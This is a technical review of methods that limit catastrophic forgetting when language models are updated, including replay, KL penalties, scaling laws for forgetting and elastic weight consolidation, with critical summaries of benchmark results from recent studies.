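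Question-and-answer sites showed the same contrast. Equal-share replay improved predictions of mathematics answers, where old pages remain useful, but worsened predictions of Stack Overflow answers to both old and current programming questions. Li and colleagues recommend giving the newest month half of the training or slightly more, as a compromise that avoids a very poor result in any one area. A developer who cares mainly about recent software would probably do better with less replay.

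The models forgot facts less than they forgot web text in general. Li and colleagues tested factual knowledge by measuring loss only on the proper nouns in Wikipedia passages. On passages that had not changed between versions, the excess loss for older months was 0.026 without replay and 0.017 with half replay. Lowering the peak learning rates reduced it to 0.010 without any replay. Performance on a given month's Wikipedia often peaked years after the model had trained on that month's crawl. The model evidently kept learning many of the same facts from later crawls. Loss averaged over every token, as on general web text, also reflects changes in page formatting and style.

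These figures all measure how well a model predicts text. Li and colleagues found that accuracy on questions was too noisy to use with models of this size, so their results do not show how many facts a user would find missing.

### Updating six released models

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy directly, on stronger models. They updated six open base models from the OLMo2, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained on text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational content, using only crawls made after each model's cutoff. The main training set had 6 billion tokens. They tested the models on Daily Oracle, a benchmark of true/false and multiple-choice questions generated automatically from daily news, which covered events before and after the cutoff.

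They scored the answers with macro-F1, which counts each possible answer equally, so a model that always answers "true" gets a low score. The table shows the change in each model's score, in points on a scale of 0 to 100, alongside its original pretraining tokens per weight.

| Model | Tokens per weight | After cutoff | Before cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 555 | +9 | +6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,870 | +2 | 0 |
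| Gemma 3 1B | 2,000 | +7 | +4 |
| OLMo2 1B | 2,740 | +5 | +5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,800 | +4 | +2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7,260 | −1 | −1 |

No model's score on older events fell by more than a point. When Öncel and colleagues retrained two of the models, the scores moved by up to 1.5 points, so the smallest changes in the table could be noise. They also tried between two and nine learning rates per model and reported the best one, which tends to make the results look better.

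It is unclear how much of the after-cutoff gain came from newly learned facts. Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from pages published after their last training crawl, about events the models could not have read about. Scores on these rose by 2.8 points on average, compared with 4.3 on the after-cutoff questions and 2.7 on the before-cutoff ones. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better handling of this kind of question, or from a general familiarity with recent affairs. However, Llama 3.2 3B improved more on more recent events, which suggests that it also learned new facts. Its scores rose by 0.2 points on events before 2024, 2.7 on the first half of 2024, 4.9 on the second half and 8.4 on the first half of 2025.

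### Answers that changed and skills that slipped

Many individual answers changed even though the averages stayed flat or rose. On true/false questions about events before the cutoff, the update turned between 8.5% and 13.1% of all answers from right to wrong, depending on the model. For OLMo2 7B, 9.3% of answers went from right to wrong (lost) and 26.0% went from wrong to right (gained). Across 191 comparisons covering different models, learning rates and datasets, each additional answer gained came with about 0.6 lost.

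These counts include lucky guesses, which matter a lot when there are only two options. For such questions, the chance correction from Harmon and colleagues is the error rate before the update times the error rate after it. OLMo2 7B's accuracy on the older true/false questions went from 62% to 69%, so the correction is 0.38 × 0.31, or 11.8%. That is more than the 9.3% of answers that went from right to wrong, so the corrected loss would be zero. It would also be zero for every other model except Llama 3.1 8B, where it would be under two points. Guessing could also explain part of the link between gains and losses, because a model that changes its guesses will produce both.

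The counts for OLMo2 7B are also inconsistent. Its gains minus its losses come to 16.7 points, which should equal the change in accuracy, but accuracy rose by only 7 points. The direction of the results is probably more reliable than the exact number of changed answers.

Every model's average score on 13 general benchmarks stayed within about one point of the original. Öncel and colleagues write that 11 of the 13 tasks stayed within two points for all models, but their detailed results show larger shifts for the OLMo2 models. OLMo2 7B dropped from 64% to 58% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and from 92% to 88% on basic arithmetic. Its score on yes/no reading questions rose from 79% to 84%.

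### What helps a model absorb new text

The models with the most pretraining per weight tended to gain least (see the tokens-per-weight column). This agrees with Marek and colleagues' experiments on small models with little spare capacity. However, with only six models, the correlation is not statistically significant, and Llama 3.1 8B gained much less than its tokens-per-weight rank would predict. The model families also differ in data and design.

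More text of lower quality brought little benefit. A broader set of 40 billion tokens gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 1B almost the same scores as the carefully filtered 6 billion, and only OLMo2 1B improved noticeably. Seven passes over the smaller set did not help Gemma much either, so repeating pages seems to add little once the model has learned what it can from them. New pages that state the same fact in other words may help more. That would fit the Wikipedia results, where knowledge of a given month kept improving for years as later crawls came in.

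The best learning rate depended on the goal. Gemma's score on news questions peaked at a rate of about 0.00003 and collapsed at 0.0003. Its average on the 13 general benchmarks was highest at 0.0003, although its arithmetic score fell from 55% to 47% at that rate. Öncel and colleagues advise using a separate set of dated questions to choose the rate. They tested the full range of rates only on Gemma, so the best values may differ for other models.

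LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank correction to them, did nearly as well as updating all the weights when the correction's rank, which sets its size, was high enough. On questions about events after the original cutoff, Llama 3.2 3B scored 48.4 before the update and 54.0 after updating all the weights. With LoRA, it scored 52.5 at rank 128 and 53.4 at rank 256. Scores on older events were almost identical in all four cases. LoRA saved memory but did not save time. It also lets a developer undo the update by removing the correction.

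### What survives post-training

The new knowledge also has to survive post-training. Öncel and colleagues applied the same SFT and DPO to OLMo2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with and without the update. On after-cutoff true/false questions, OLMo2 7B scored 57% with the update and 52% without it after SFT alone, and 59% and 52% after both SFT and DPO. The gains on multiple-choice questions were only one or two points.

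The results for Llama were mixed. Accuracy on after-cutoff multiple-choice questions was 47% with an update at a learning rate of 0.00001 followed by SFT, compared with 38% without the update. On true/false questions, accuracy rose from 53% to 55% but macro-F1 fell from 52 to 47, which suggests that the model had begun to favor one of the two answers. Öncel and colleagues state that the updated Llama did better in both formats, which is true of accuracy but not of macro-F1 on true/false questions. Adding DPO then lowered its overall score slightly.

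### Why one study found forgetting and the other did not

Öncel and colleagues credit recrawled pages, which act as hidden replay. Common Crawl repeatedly visits many of the same addresses, and FineWeb-Edu removes duplicates only within each crawl. In the crawls they used, about 30–40% of the addresses were new and the rest had appeared in an earlier crawl, so training on "new" text repeats a good deal of old text. The share that predates a model's cutoff must be somewhat lower than these figures imply, because a page that first appeared after the cutoff also counts as a repeat when the crawler revisits it.

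Hidden replay can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues also removed duplicates only within each month and their models still forgot. One of their tests does support the idea, though. When they trained models with half replay and removed pages that repeated text from up to ten months of crawls, the excess loss on older NumPy documentation rose from 0.029 to 0.085, while results on Wikipedia improved slightly. Repeated pages apparently protected a subject that is rare on the web and did little for common ones. They did not try this without deliberate replay, where the effect might have been larger.

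The size of the updates probably matters more. The 6 billion tokens in the main set amount to 0.3% of Gemma's original pretraining and 0.04% of Llama 3.1 8B's. In the 440-billion-token version of TiC-LM, the updates contained three times as many tokens as the initial training and spanned 11 years. Those models also forgot little at first, with an excess loss of 0.002 in the ten-month trial. Öncel and colleagues did test repeated updating by training Llama 3.2 3B on three half-year periods in turn. Its score on events before 2024 was 53.6 at the start and 53.5 at the end. This is encouraging, but three rounds are weak evidence of what would happen over a hundred.

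The studies also measure forgetting differently. Öncel and colleagues compare each model with an earlier version of itself on questions about the news. Li and colleagues compare their models with one trained on every month of data at once, and score them on every token of old web pages. A model can remember as much as it did before and still score worse than one trained on all the data together. Li and colleagues also found only mild forgetting on the proper nouns in Wikipedia, their closest measure to the news questions.

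A direct test would be to train the same model on post-cutoff text with and without the recrawled pages. Öncel and colleagues consider a strict separation of old and new text infeasible because most developers do not publish their training data. They also note that in earlier work, removing duplicates across all crawls lowered text quality. But OLMo2's training data is public, so researchers could attempt the comparison on that model. Until someone does, a developer making one small update from a general web crawl has good reason to expect little forgetting. A long series of updates, or an update on text with few old pages, calls for deliberate replay.

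### Stated and effective cutoffs

Recrawled pages can also make a model's knowledge older than its stated cutoff. According to Öncel and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues found in *Dated Data* (2024) that effective cutoffs often lag behind reported ones. One cause is that new crawls contain outdated text. Suppose a company changes its chief executive in May and a developer trains on a crawl from June. A few pages give the new name, but thousands of recrawled older pages still give the old one, and the model may well learn the old name better. Li and colleagues cite a study by Zhao and colleagues in which pretrained models answered mostly with knowledge from years before their cutoff.

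A developer who adds one month of crawled text can move the stated cutoff forward by a month but the effective cutoff by less. Heavy replay should widen this gap because it repeats the old versions of changed facts even more.

Not all developers publish their models' knowledge cutoffs. Öncel and colleagues used documented cutoffs of December 2023 for the OLMo2 and Llama models and August 2024 for Gemma. Qwen's developers don't publish one, so Öncel and colleagues had to assume a cutoff and left Qwen out of their main results. Readers also can't tell from a published cutoff whether the developer retrained the model or continued from an older one, or how much old text went into the update.

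Some developers have published such details for other kinds of continued pretraining. Ibrahim and colleagues report that DeepSeek trained an existing model on 6 trillion more tokens, with 30% replay, to improve its coding. DeepSeek started from a checkpoint whose learning rate had not yet decayed, so it didn't need to re-warm the rate. Users can estimate the effective cutoff of a model with an unknown history by testing it on questions dated month by month and seeing when accuracy starts to fall.

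## Replay during fine-tuning, with stored or self-generated text

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually can't replay the old training data, because most developers of open-weight models do not publish it. The model learned to imitate that data, so text sampled from the model should resemble it and may serve as a substitute. Marek and colleagues found that such samples generally prevented forgetting as well as real data did, except in small models whose capacity long pretraining had nearly used up.

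### Earlier forms of replay

OpenAI had GPT-3's original training data when it built InstructGPT, an early assistant based on that model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first trained GPT-3 on answers written by people. They then used reinforcement learning to raise its answers' scores from a reward model trained on human rankings. The resulting model did worse than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, and on French-to-English translation. They called this an example of an "alignment tax".

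Their remedy was to mix the reinforcement learning updates with updates that made pretraining text more probable:

objective = reward objective + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the coefficient γ sets the strength of the second term. Setting γ to zero gives plain reinforcement learning. The second term is the next-token loss with its sign reversed, so including it adds ordinary replay to reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the performance losses on these tests without making human raters like the answers any less.

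Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, tried to manage without the original data. Their method has three steps:

1. Show the base model two examples of an old task and have it write new ones in the same style.
2. Discard the answers and have the latest fine-tuned model write replacements.
3. Group the results by similarity and keep those nearest the center of each group.

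The base model generates the new examples because fine-tuning on specific tasks weakens a model's ability to continue a pattern from a prompt. The answers come from the latest model, which retains knowledge from the earlier training stages.

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b on ten tasks in sequence, with 2,000 examples per task. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its overlap with reference answers.

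| Replay data | Final average | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | −53.6 |
| 1% of real examples, chosen at random | 60.6 | −5.7 |
| 10% of real examples, chosen at random | 61.5 | −4.0 |
| Self-synthesized examples | 63.2 | −1.6 |
| No sequence: all tasks trained together | 64.7 | – |

Replaying even 1% of the real examples prevented most of the loss. Synthetic examples did slightly better, probably because the model already tended to give the answers they contained. Generating them still used stored data, since the examples in the prompts came from 1% of the real training set, but a developer could write similar ones by hand.

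### Two ways to score replayed text

Marek and colleagues removed the examples too. They add a replay term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

total loss = new-task loss + λ × replay loss

where λ sets how strongly training protects old behavior. They compare two versions of the replay loss. The next-token version trains the model to predict the replayed text, as in pretraining. The KL version runs a frozen copy of the original model on the same text and penalizes the KL divergence between its predictions and those of the model in training.

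On text sampled from the original model, the two versions have the same gradient on average. The KL divergence is the average, over such text x, of

ln p_old(x) − ln p_new(x)

The first term does not depend on the new weights, so training can change only the second, which is the next-token loss.

The next-token loss on sampled text is noisier than the KL loss. Suppose the old model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, and the new model gives the same probabilities. The KL gradient is then zero. The next-token loss depends only on the sampled token. If that token is "Paris", the gradient raises the score of "Paris" in proportion to 0.1. If it is "Lyon", the gradient lowers the score of "Paris" in proportion to 0.9. These changes cancel over many samples (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9), but in a small batch they may not, and the new model then changes even though it already matches the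 old one.

When the text comes from another source, the next-token loss trains the model to imitate it, while the KL loss uses it only as input for comparing predictions.

### Sampling without a prompt

Before fine-tuning, Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model and sample text from it up to a fixed length, without adjusting its token probabilities. For their small base models, each sequence starts with a label that identifies the training dataset. Without this label, the model would have no indication of which dataset's text to produce, and its measured loss would rise even if it had forgotten nothing.

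Instruction-tuned models are harder to sample replay text from. Developers usually train them only on the assistant's side of a conversation, so they may be unable to write realistic user requests, and nobody has a list of requests that covers everything a model has learned. Marek and colleagues instead prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with only the marker that opens a document in pretraining, and it produced text that looked like pretraining data. The first three samples began with the title of a clinical trial, a discussion of Cinderella and Python code, respectively.

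### From toy tasks to Verilog

The first test used a model with 2 million weights and four tasks on three-digit numbers: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1000. With ordinary sequential training, accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned each new one. Replay with self-generated examples eliminated the forgetting.

The second test was closer to practice, using a model with 205 million weights pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and then fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics well, but its pretraining loss rose. The KL penalty reduced forgetting the most, and self-generated text worked as well as the real pretraining data. The next-token version was slightly worse. These runs used a strong penalty (λ = 10) and a low learning rate of 0.00001.

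They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Llama's pretraining data is not public, so they used OLMo 3's pretraining data as a substitute and compared it with self-generated text. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge.

The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with either kind of text, but next-token training on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that it forced the model to learn a second new body of text besides the Verilog. The KL penalty is therefore the better choice for a developer who borrows replay data from another model.

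These three benchmarks do not test how the model behaves as an assistant. CapTrack found that fine-tuning can make a model refuse more often or give shorter answers even while its factual scores remain steady. Replaying text that resembles web pages may do little to prevent this, so some developers replay assistant data instead. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a mix for further training of Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with public post-training data. The mix combines some of that data with general examples and reasoning traces that the unmodified model generated. When the original data is unavailable, *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) proposes using the model to reconstruct general instruction data and mixing it with the new examples.

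### Models with no room left

Replay can't protect old knowledge if the model has no spare capacity for new knowledge. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model stores 2 to 4 bits per weight. Their model with 6 million weights would therefore hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes, but they pretrained it on up to 100 billion tokens.

They extended the English and Spanish experiment described earlier to models that differed in size and length of pretraining, and varied the strength of the KL penalty. Each run ended when the model reached a target loss on Spanish or completed 100 passes over the data. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the models that were small or had trained longest never reached the target. At equal pretraining loss, larger models forgot less.

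Replay still affected forgetting more than model size did. In separate runs on mathematical text, a fixed KL penalty reduced forgetting far more than using a larger model did.

It is hard to tell which released models are near their capacity. Marek and colleagues infer spare capacity from a model's size and pretraining loss, and did not measure stored information directly. Llama 3.2 1B saw about 7,000 tokens per weight in pretraining, far more than the 20 tokens per weight of their small models with the most spare capacity, and it still learned Verilog with little forgetting. The amount of new information presumably matters too, and one programming language may not add much.

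### Higher learning rates and the cost of replay

Replay also lets developers fine-tune faster. Marek and colleagues found that with replay they could use a high learning rate, reach the same Spanish loss in much less time, and avoid most of the forgetting that a high rate normally causes.

The two-weight example from the start of this report shows how this can work. The old gradient was (1, 0), the new gradient was (−1, 1) and the step size was 0.1. A step along the new gradient alone raised the old loss by 0.1 and lowered the new loss by 0.2. Replay with λ = 1 adds the two gradients to give (0, 1). To first order, a step along this sum leaves the old loss unchanged but lowers the new loss by only 0.1. Doubling the step size lowers the new loss by the full 0.2, still without changing the old loss to first order. In a real model the curvature effect grows with longer steps, but replay recomputes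 the old gradient at each step and can correct some of the drift.

Replay adds a moderate amount of compute. By default, Marek and colleagues used one replayed sequence for every four new ones, which adds about 25% to the compute for each step. The KL version also runs the frozen model on the replayed text, which takes roughly a third as much compute as training on it, so the increase rises to about 33%. Generating the samples takes additional compute, but only once. Training for fewer steps at a higher learning rate may more than offset these additions.

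### How much replay is enough

A very small share of old data can prevent most forgetting when the new dataset is small. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, ran 1,500 fine-tuning experiments to measure this. They pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, and fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text, including scientific papers, emails and code. The fine-tuning sets ranged from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and between 0% and 5% of the training mix was original pretraining text. They stopped each run at its best loss on held-out new text and fitted this formula:

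rise in pretraining loss = A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

Here D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of weights and p is the replayed share. The other letters are constants that depend on the kind of text. More new data increases forgetting because training runs longer before it reaches its best point. A larger model forgets less, and replay reduces forgetting as much as making the model 1 + Bp times larger.

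For scientific papers from arXiv, the fitted constants are A = 1523, B = 544, α = 0.74, β = 0.30 and E = 0.06. With the smallest model, 30 million new tokens and no replay, the first term is 1523 × 175 / 430,000, or 0.62, and adding E gives a rise of 0.68 nats. With 1% replay, 1 + Bp is 6.44. Raising that to the power 0.74 gives about 4, so the first term falls to 0.16 and the total rise to 0.22 nats. The same calculation gives the other values below.

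| Replayed share | Rise in loss, 41 million weights | Rise in loss, 1.27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Bethune and colleagues' summary that 1% replay prevents forgetting is fair for the largest model, but the smallest still ends up with a perplexity about 24% higher than before fine-tuning. The benefit also depends on the data, with B at 9,135 for a set of generated mathematics problems, which look nothing like web text, and only 287 for Wikipedia.

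No amount of replay removes the term E, which Bethune and colleagues attribute to raising the learning rate above its final pretraining value. Even training on pretraining text alone at that rate would undo some of the benefit of the earlier learning-rate decay, much as re-warming did in the experiments on the Pile.

The formula was fitted on models with at most 334 million weights and 3 million new tokens, yet it predicted the pretraining loss of larger runs with an average error of only 0.83%. That error is a percentage of the whole loss, so on a loss of 3 nats it would be 0.025 nats, a sizable part of the 0.11 nats that forgetting added to the largest model's loss.

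All five models had trained on 100 tokens per weight, and the formula has no term for the length of pretraining. If Marek and colleagues are right about capacity, the formula will underestimate forgetting in small models with much longer pretraining. It also covers only short updates, whereas the continued pretraining runs in the previous section added billions of tokens and used 5% to 50% replay.

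A 1% share is also a far weaker safeguard than the one Marek and colleagues used. In a mixed batch, it corresponds to a λ of about 0.01, a thousandth of the value in their mathematics experiment. They wanted to minimize forgetting, while Bethune and colleagues looked for the smallest share that helps.

### Which stored examples to replay

A developer who has old data needs to keep very little of it. In one run with 1% replay, the smallest model reached its best point after training on only about 600,000 pretraining tokens. But the stored sample can be too small. When Bethune and colleagues cut it to as few as 32,000 tokens and fine-tuned on a large dataset, the model trained on the same passages many times, overfitted to them, and forgot more of everything else.

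In *MSSR*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) also choose when to replay each example, by analogy with spaced repetition in human study. Each stored example has a "memory strength" that starts at 1 and decays during training, faster if the model's loss on the example is high. Replaying the example resets its strength to 1 and slows later decay. Examples with lower strength are more likely to be replayed. In the simplest setting, an example with a strength of 0.3 is three times as likely to be replayed as one with a strength of 0.9. The gaps between replay sessions also lengthen over time.

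They tested this on a sequence of 11 tasks. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy, in percent, on four of the tasks, listed in training order.

| Method | News topics | Science questions (ARC) | School math (GSM8K) | Easiest competition math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 62.2 | 38.5 | 54.0 | 87.3 |
| Replay at fixed intervals | 76.4 | 43.2 | 70.6 | 84.1 |
| MSSR | 78.1 | 56.9 | 74.8 | 86.4 |

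For Qwen, simple replay provided most of the improvement on news and school math, and the schedule added a few more points. On ARC, though, most of the improvement came from the schedule. Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse on news topics and ARC with fixed replay than with no replay. MSSR took 5% more time and used 6% more memory than fixed replay.

The evidence for lengthening the gaps is weaker. Lu and colleagues report the same comparison between fixed and lengthening gaps in two tables, with different results. Average accuracy with fixed gaps is 84.6% in one table and 76.1% in the other. Lengthening the gaps improves accuracy by 4.5 points in the first and 2.4 in the second.

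### Effects on the new task

In the last column of that table, Qwen did slightly better on the easiest competition problems without replay, which fits the common worry that time spent on old tasks leaves less for new ones. Marek and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that too much replay limits new learning. Bethune and colleagues found that replay shares of up to 5% barely changed the best loss on new text, though training took longer to reach it. When new data was scarce, a little replay lowered that loss.

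Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found larger benefits with much more replay. They pretrained models with 150 million weights on general web text and fine-tuned them on only 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions, repeated many times. They kept the total number of training steps fixed and tried replay shares of 25% and up. They calculated that ordinary fine-tuning would need 1.87 times as much new data to reach the same loss for instructions, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code. Code, which differed most from the web text, tolerated the least replay.

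Loss falls slowly as data grows, so these multipliers make the improvement in loss look larger than it is. In the formula that Bethune and colleagues fitted for arXiv papers, 1.87 times as much data lowers the reducible part of the loss by only about 6%. The two studies may therefore disagree less than they seem to.

Kotha and Liang also tested models with 8 billion weights. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fine-tuned on demonstrations of web browsing, chose the right action 32.86% of the time without replay. Mixing in general instruction data raised accuracy by up to 4.5%, more than demonstrations from a different browsing dataset did. In a second test, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque, and replaying English web text improved its answers to Basque questions by up to 2%. Both tests used substitute data with the next-token loss, the combination that increased forgetting in the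 Verilog experiment. The results don't conflict, because these scores measure performance on the new task, not forgetting.

Kotha and Liang offer two possible explanations. The loss jumps during the first steps of fine-tuning, and replay may reduce the jump or give the model more time to recover. Replay may also stop the model from overfitting to a small dataset. It reduced overfitting in a simple regression problem they built, although well-tuned weight decay (a penalty on large weights) worked better there. In the language models, weight decay helped much less than replay.

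Larger replay shares require more training steps. If a developer keeps all the new data and devotes a share ρ of the steps to replay, training takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps, which is twice as many at 50% replay and about 1% more at 1% replay. Kotha and Liang consider the increase generally acceptable because computing power rarely limits fine-tuning.

### What replay cannot replace

Replaying old data during an update can't make up for leaving the new data out of pretraining. Researchers tested this with about 300 million tokens of written music. They pretrained some one-billion-parameter models on general text alone, and others on general text mixed with a small share of the music, repeated many times. They then fine-tuned all the models on the music with 0%, 10% or 20% replay of general text. The models that had seen the music during pretraining predicted it better at every replay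 rate. Ten percent replay helped the other models, but they still predicted the music much worse than the early-exposure models did without replay. When fine-tuned on a chemistry collection, early-exposure models also forgot less general text, since they had less left to learn.

Kotha and Liang found the same for two of their three subjects. In runs that used one continuous learning-rate schedule, replay alone made instruction data worth 2.06 times as much, and also moving some of that data into pretraining raised this to 4.80 times. The figure rose from 1.85 to 2.49 for mathematics but stayed at 1.53 for code, where moving data into pretraining added no benefit beyond replay.

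Early exposure is an option only for developers who run the pretraining themselves, and it needs a reasonably large dataset. With 3 million tokens of music, the models saw the same pieces so often during a long pretraining run that they overfitted, and early exposure could leave them worse at predicting new music than fine-tuning alone.

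## Penalizing changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a term to the training loss that penalizes changes to the weights that old tasks depend on. Developers need old data only once, to measure each weight's importance before the update. In the web-crawl experiments described earlier, EWC removed about a third of the excess loss on old text, while replay removed nearly all of it. EWC is therefore mainly of interest to developers who can't use replay.

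### From probability to a penalty

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, treat training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. For a model with weights w that learns from old data and then new data, Bayes' rule gives

ln p(w | old, new) = ln p(new | w) + ln p(w | old) − constant

The first term on the right is the new loss with its sign reversed. The second covers everything the old data imply about the weights, and nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate p(w | old) with a Gaussian (a bell curve) centered on the old weights w*, with a separate width for each weight. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, so

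ln p(w | old) ≈ constant − ½ × sum of F_i (w_i − w_i*)²

Here F_i is one divided by the variance of weight i. It is large when the old data leave that weight little room to move. Reversing the signs turns the search for the most probable weights into a search for the lowest loss. A strength λ then sets how much the old task counts:

total loss = new loss + (λ/2) × sum of F_i (w_i − w_i*)²

With λ = 1, the penalty is the curvature formula for forgetting, ½ dᵀHd, with the off-diagonal entries of H set to zero.

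Suppose two weights have importances of 10 and 0.1 and old values of 0. The new task's loss is half the squared distance from the point where both weights equal 1. With λ = 1, a weight with importance F settles where the pull toward the new task, 1 − w, equals the pull back toward its old value, F × w. This gives w = 1/(1 + F).

| | First weight | Second weight | Rise in old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
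| Before the update | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| No penalty | 1 | 1 | 5.05 | 0 |
| EWC | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.083 | 0.42 |
| Equal penalty on both weights | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.083 | 0.76 |

The last row penalizes changes to every weight equally, just strongly enough to protect the old task as well as EWC does. This blocks much more of the new learning because it also restricts changes to the second weight, which the old task barely uses.

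Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same contrast in a small network that learned to read handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way for each task. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task well and remembered the first.

"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" also reports a test of elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on a network trained to play sets of ten Atari games, with a maximum score of 1 per game. The network's total score stayed below 1 without EWC, but it learned several games when EWC was used. The system also had separate replay memories and a few separate weights for each game, so EWC was not its only protection against forgetting.

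### Estimating importance from squared gradients

The importance F_i comes from the Fisher information, which is the average squared slope of the log-probability of an answer with respect to weight i. In the earlier example, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1. If one weight sets the gap between their scores, the slope is 0.1 for "Paris" and −0.9 for "Lyon". Weighted by the answers' probabilities, these slopes average to zero, so the average slope can't be used to measure the weight's importance. The average squared slope is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which here equals the curvature of the loss.

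Calculating importance exactly requires a separate gradient for every possible answer. That is impractical for a language model such as Qwen2.5, which chooses among about 152,000 tokens at each position. Most programs use only the answer recorded in the data, and many save time by combining the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them. Combining gradients first can make the estimate for a single batch badly wrong, because they can cancel. In the example, a batch with nine "Paris" answers and one "Lyon" gives an estimated importance of zero.

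*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared these estimates on a small image classifier that learned five tasks in sequence. Final accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 84.9% with exact importances and about 83.3% with either shortcut. Exact importances from only 500 examples per task gave 84.6%, so van de Ven recommends using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula. On an easier digit test, the batch shortcut needed a strength λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version. A developer who copies λ from another paper therefore also needs to copy its method of estimating importance.

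EWC also stores the old value and the importance of every weight. For a model with 2 billion weights, at four bytes per number, this takes 16 gigabytes on top of the usual training memory.

### Teaching Gemma 2 Lithuanian

*Unsupervised Pretraining for Neural Machine Translation Using Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2020) proposed using EWC to preserve language-model pretraining inside a translation system. In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) applied EWC to all 2 billion weights of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model. They trained the model on a tenth of the Lithuanian text in CulturaX, a large web collection. They had no access to Gemma's original training data, so they estimated each weight's importance from the English questions and answers in MMLU.

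They tried six penalty strengths between 0 and 10¹², and each run took about four hours on eight H100 processors. Without a penalty, average accuracy on seven benchmarks dropped sharply. EWC reduced the English losses on all seven and improved Lithuanian results on five. Of the seven, only MMLU had been used to estimate importance. The model trained without a penalty also lost much of its ability to solve school math problems, probably because the Lithuanian web text contained little mathematics.

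The right penalty strength is hard to identify from these runs. Šliogeris and colleagues report that the model kept its mathematical ability at strengths above 10⁶, while its Lithuanian answers were most fluent below 10⁹. They tested no strengths between those two values. At 10¹², the model hardly changed.

It is also unclear how much EWC helps beyond what a lower learning rate would achieve. Šliogeris and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002, about seven times the rate that worked best for Gemma 3 1B on news questions in the experiments by Öncel and colleagues. In the web-crawl experiments, a lower peak rate prevented almost as much forgetting as EWC did. Šliogeris and colleagues did not compare EWC with a lower rate or with replay, and they acknowledge that they lack comparisons with other methods.

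### Penalizing changes to adapters

Applying the penalty only to a LoRA adapter requires far fewer computing resources. The adapter is the product of two small matrices, B × A, added to selected weight matrices. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before, and the starting values of A and B serve as w*.

Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, call this method LaLoRA. They tested it by training Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K math problems:

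1. Attach an adapter to the base model.
2. Take four examples from each of three benchmarks (WinoGrande, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag) as a substitute for the unpublished pretraining data, and estimate importance from their squared gradients.
3. Fine-tune the adapter on the math problems with the penalty added to the loss.

After training, plain LoRA averaged 60.9% accuracy on the three older benchmarks and scored 24.8% on the math problems. LaLoRA scored 64.9% and 24.0%, which is 4.0 points higher on old abilities and 0.8 points lower on the new task. Estimating importance took less than a second per benchmark. The penalty added about 6 milliseconds to a training step of roughly 0.8 seconds and used an extra 40 megabytes of memory.

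An equal penalty on all adapter weights, which needs no old data, is the right comparison for judging whether weighting the penalty by importance helps. The table pairs settings that kept about the same accuracy on the old benchmarks. Where several settings did, it shows the one that scored best on the new task.

| Model and new task | Method | Old benchmarks | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | Equal penalty | 65.7 | 19.1 |
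| Llama 3B, GSM8K | LaLoRA | 65.7 | 24.9 |
| Llama 3B, MATH | Equal penalty | 65.7 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3B, MATH | LaLoRA | 65.9 | 6.6 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | Equal penalty | 70.4 | 35.6 |
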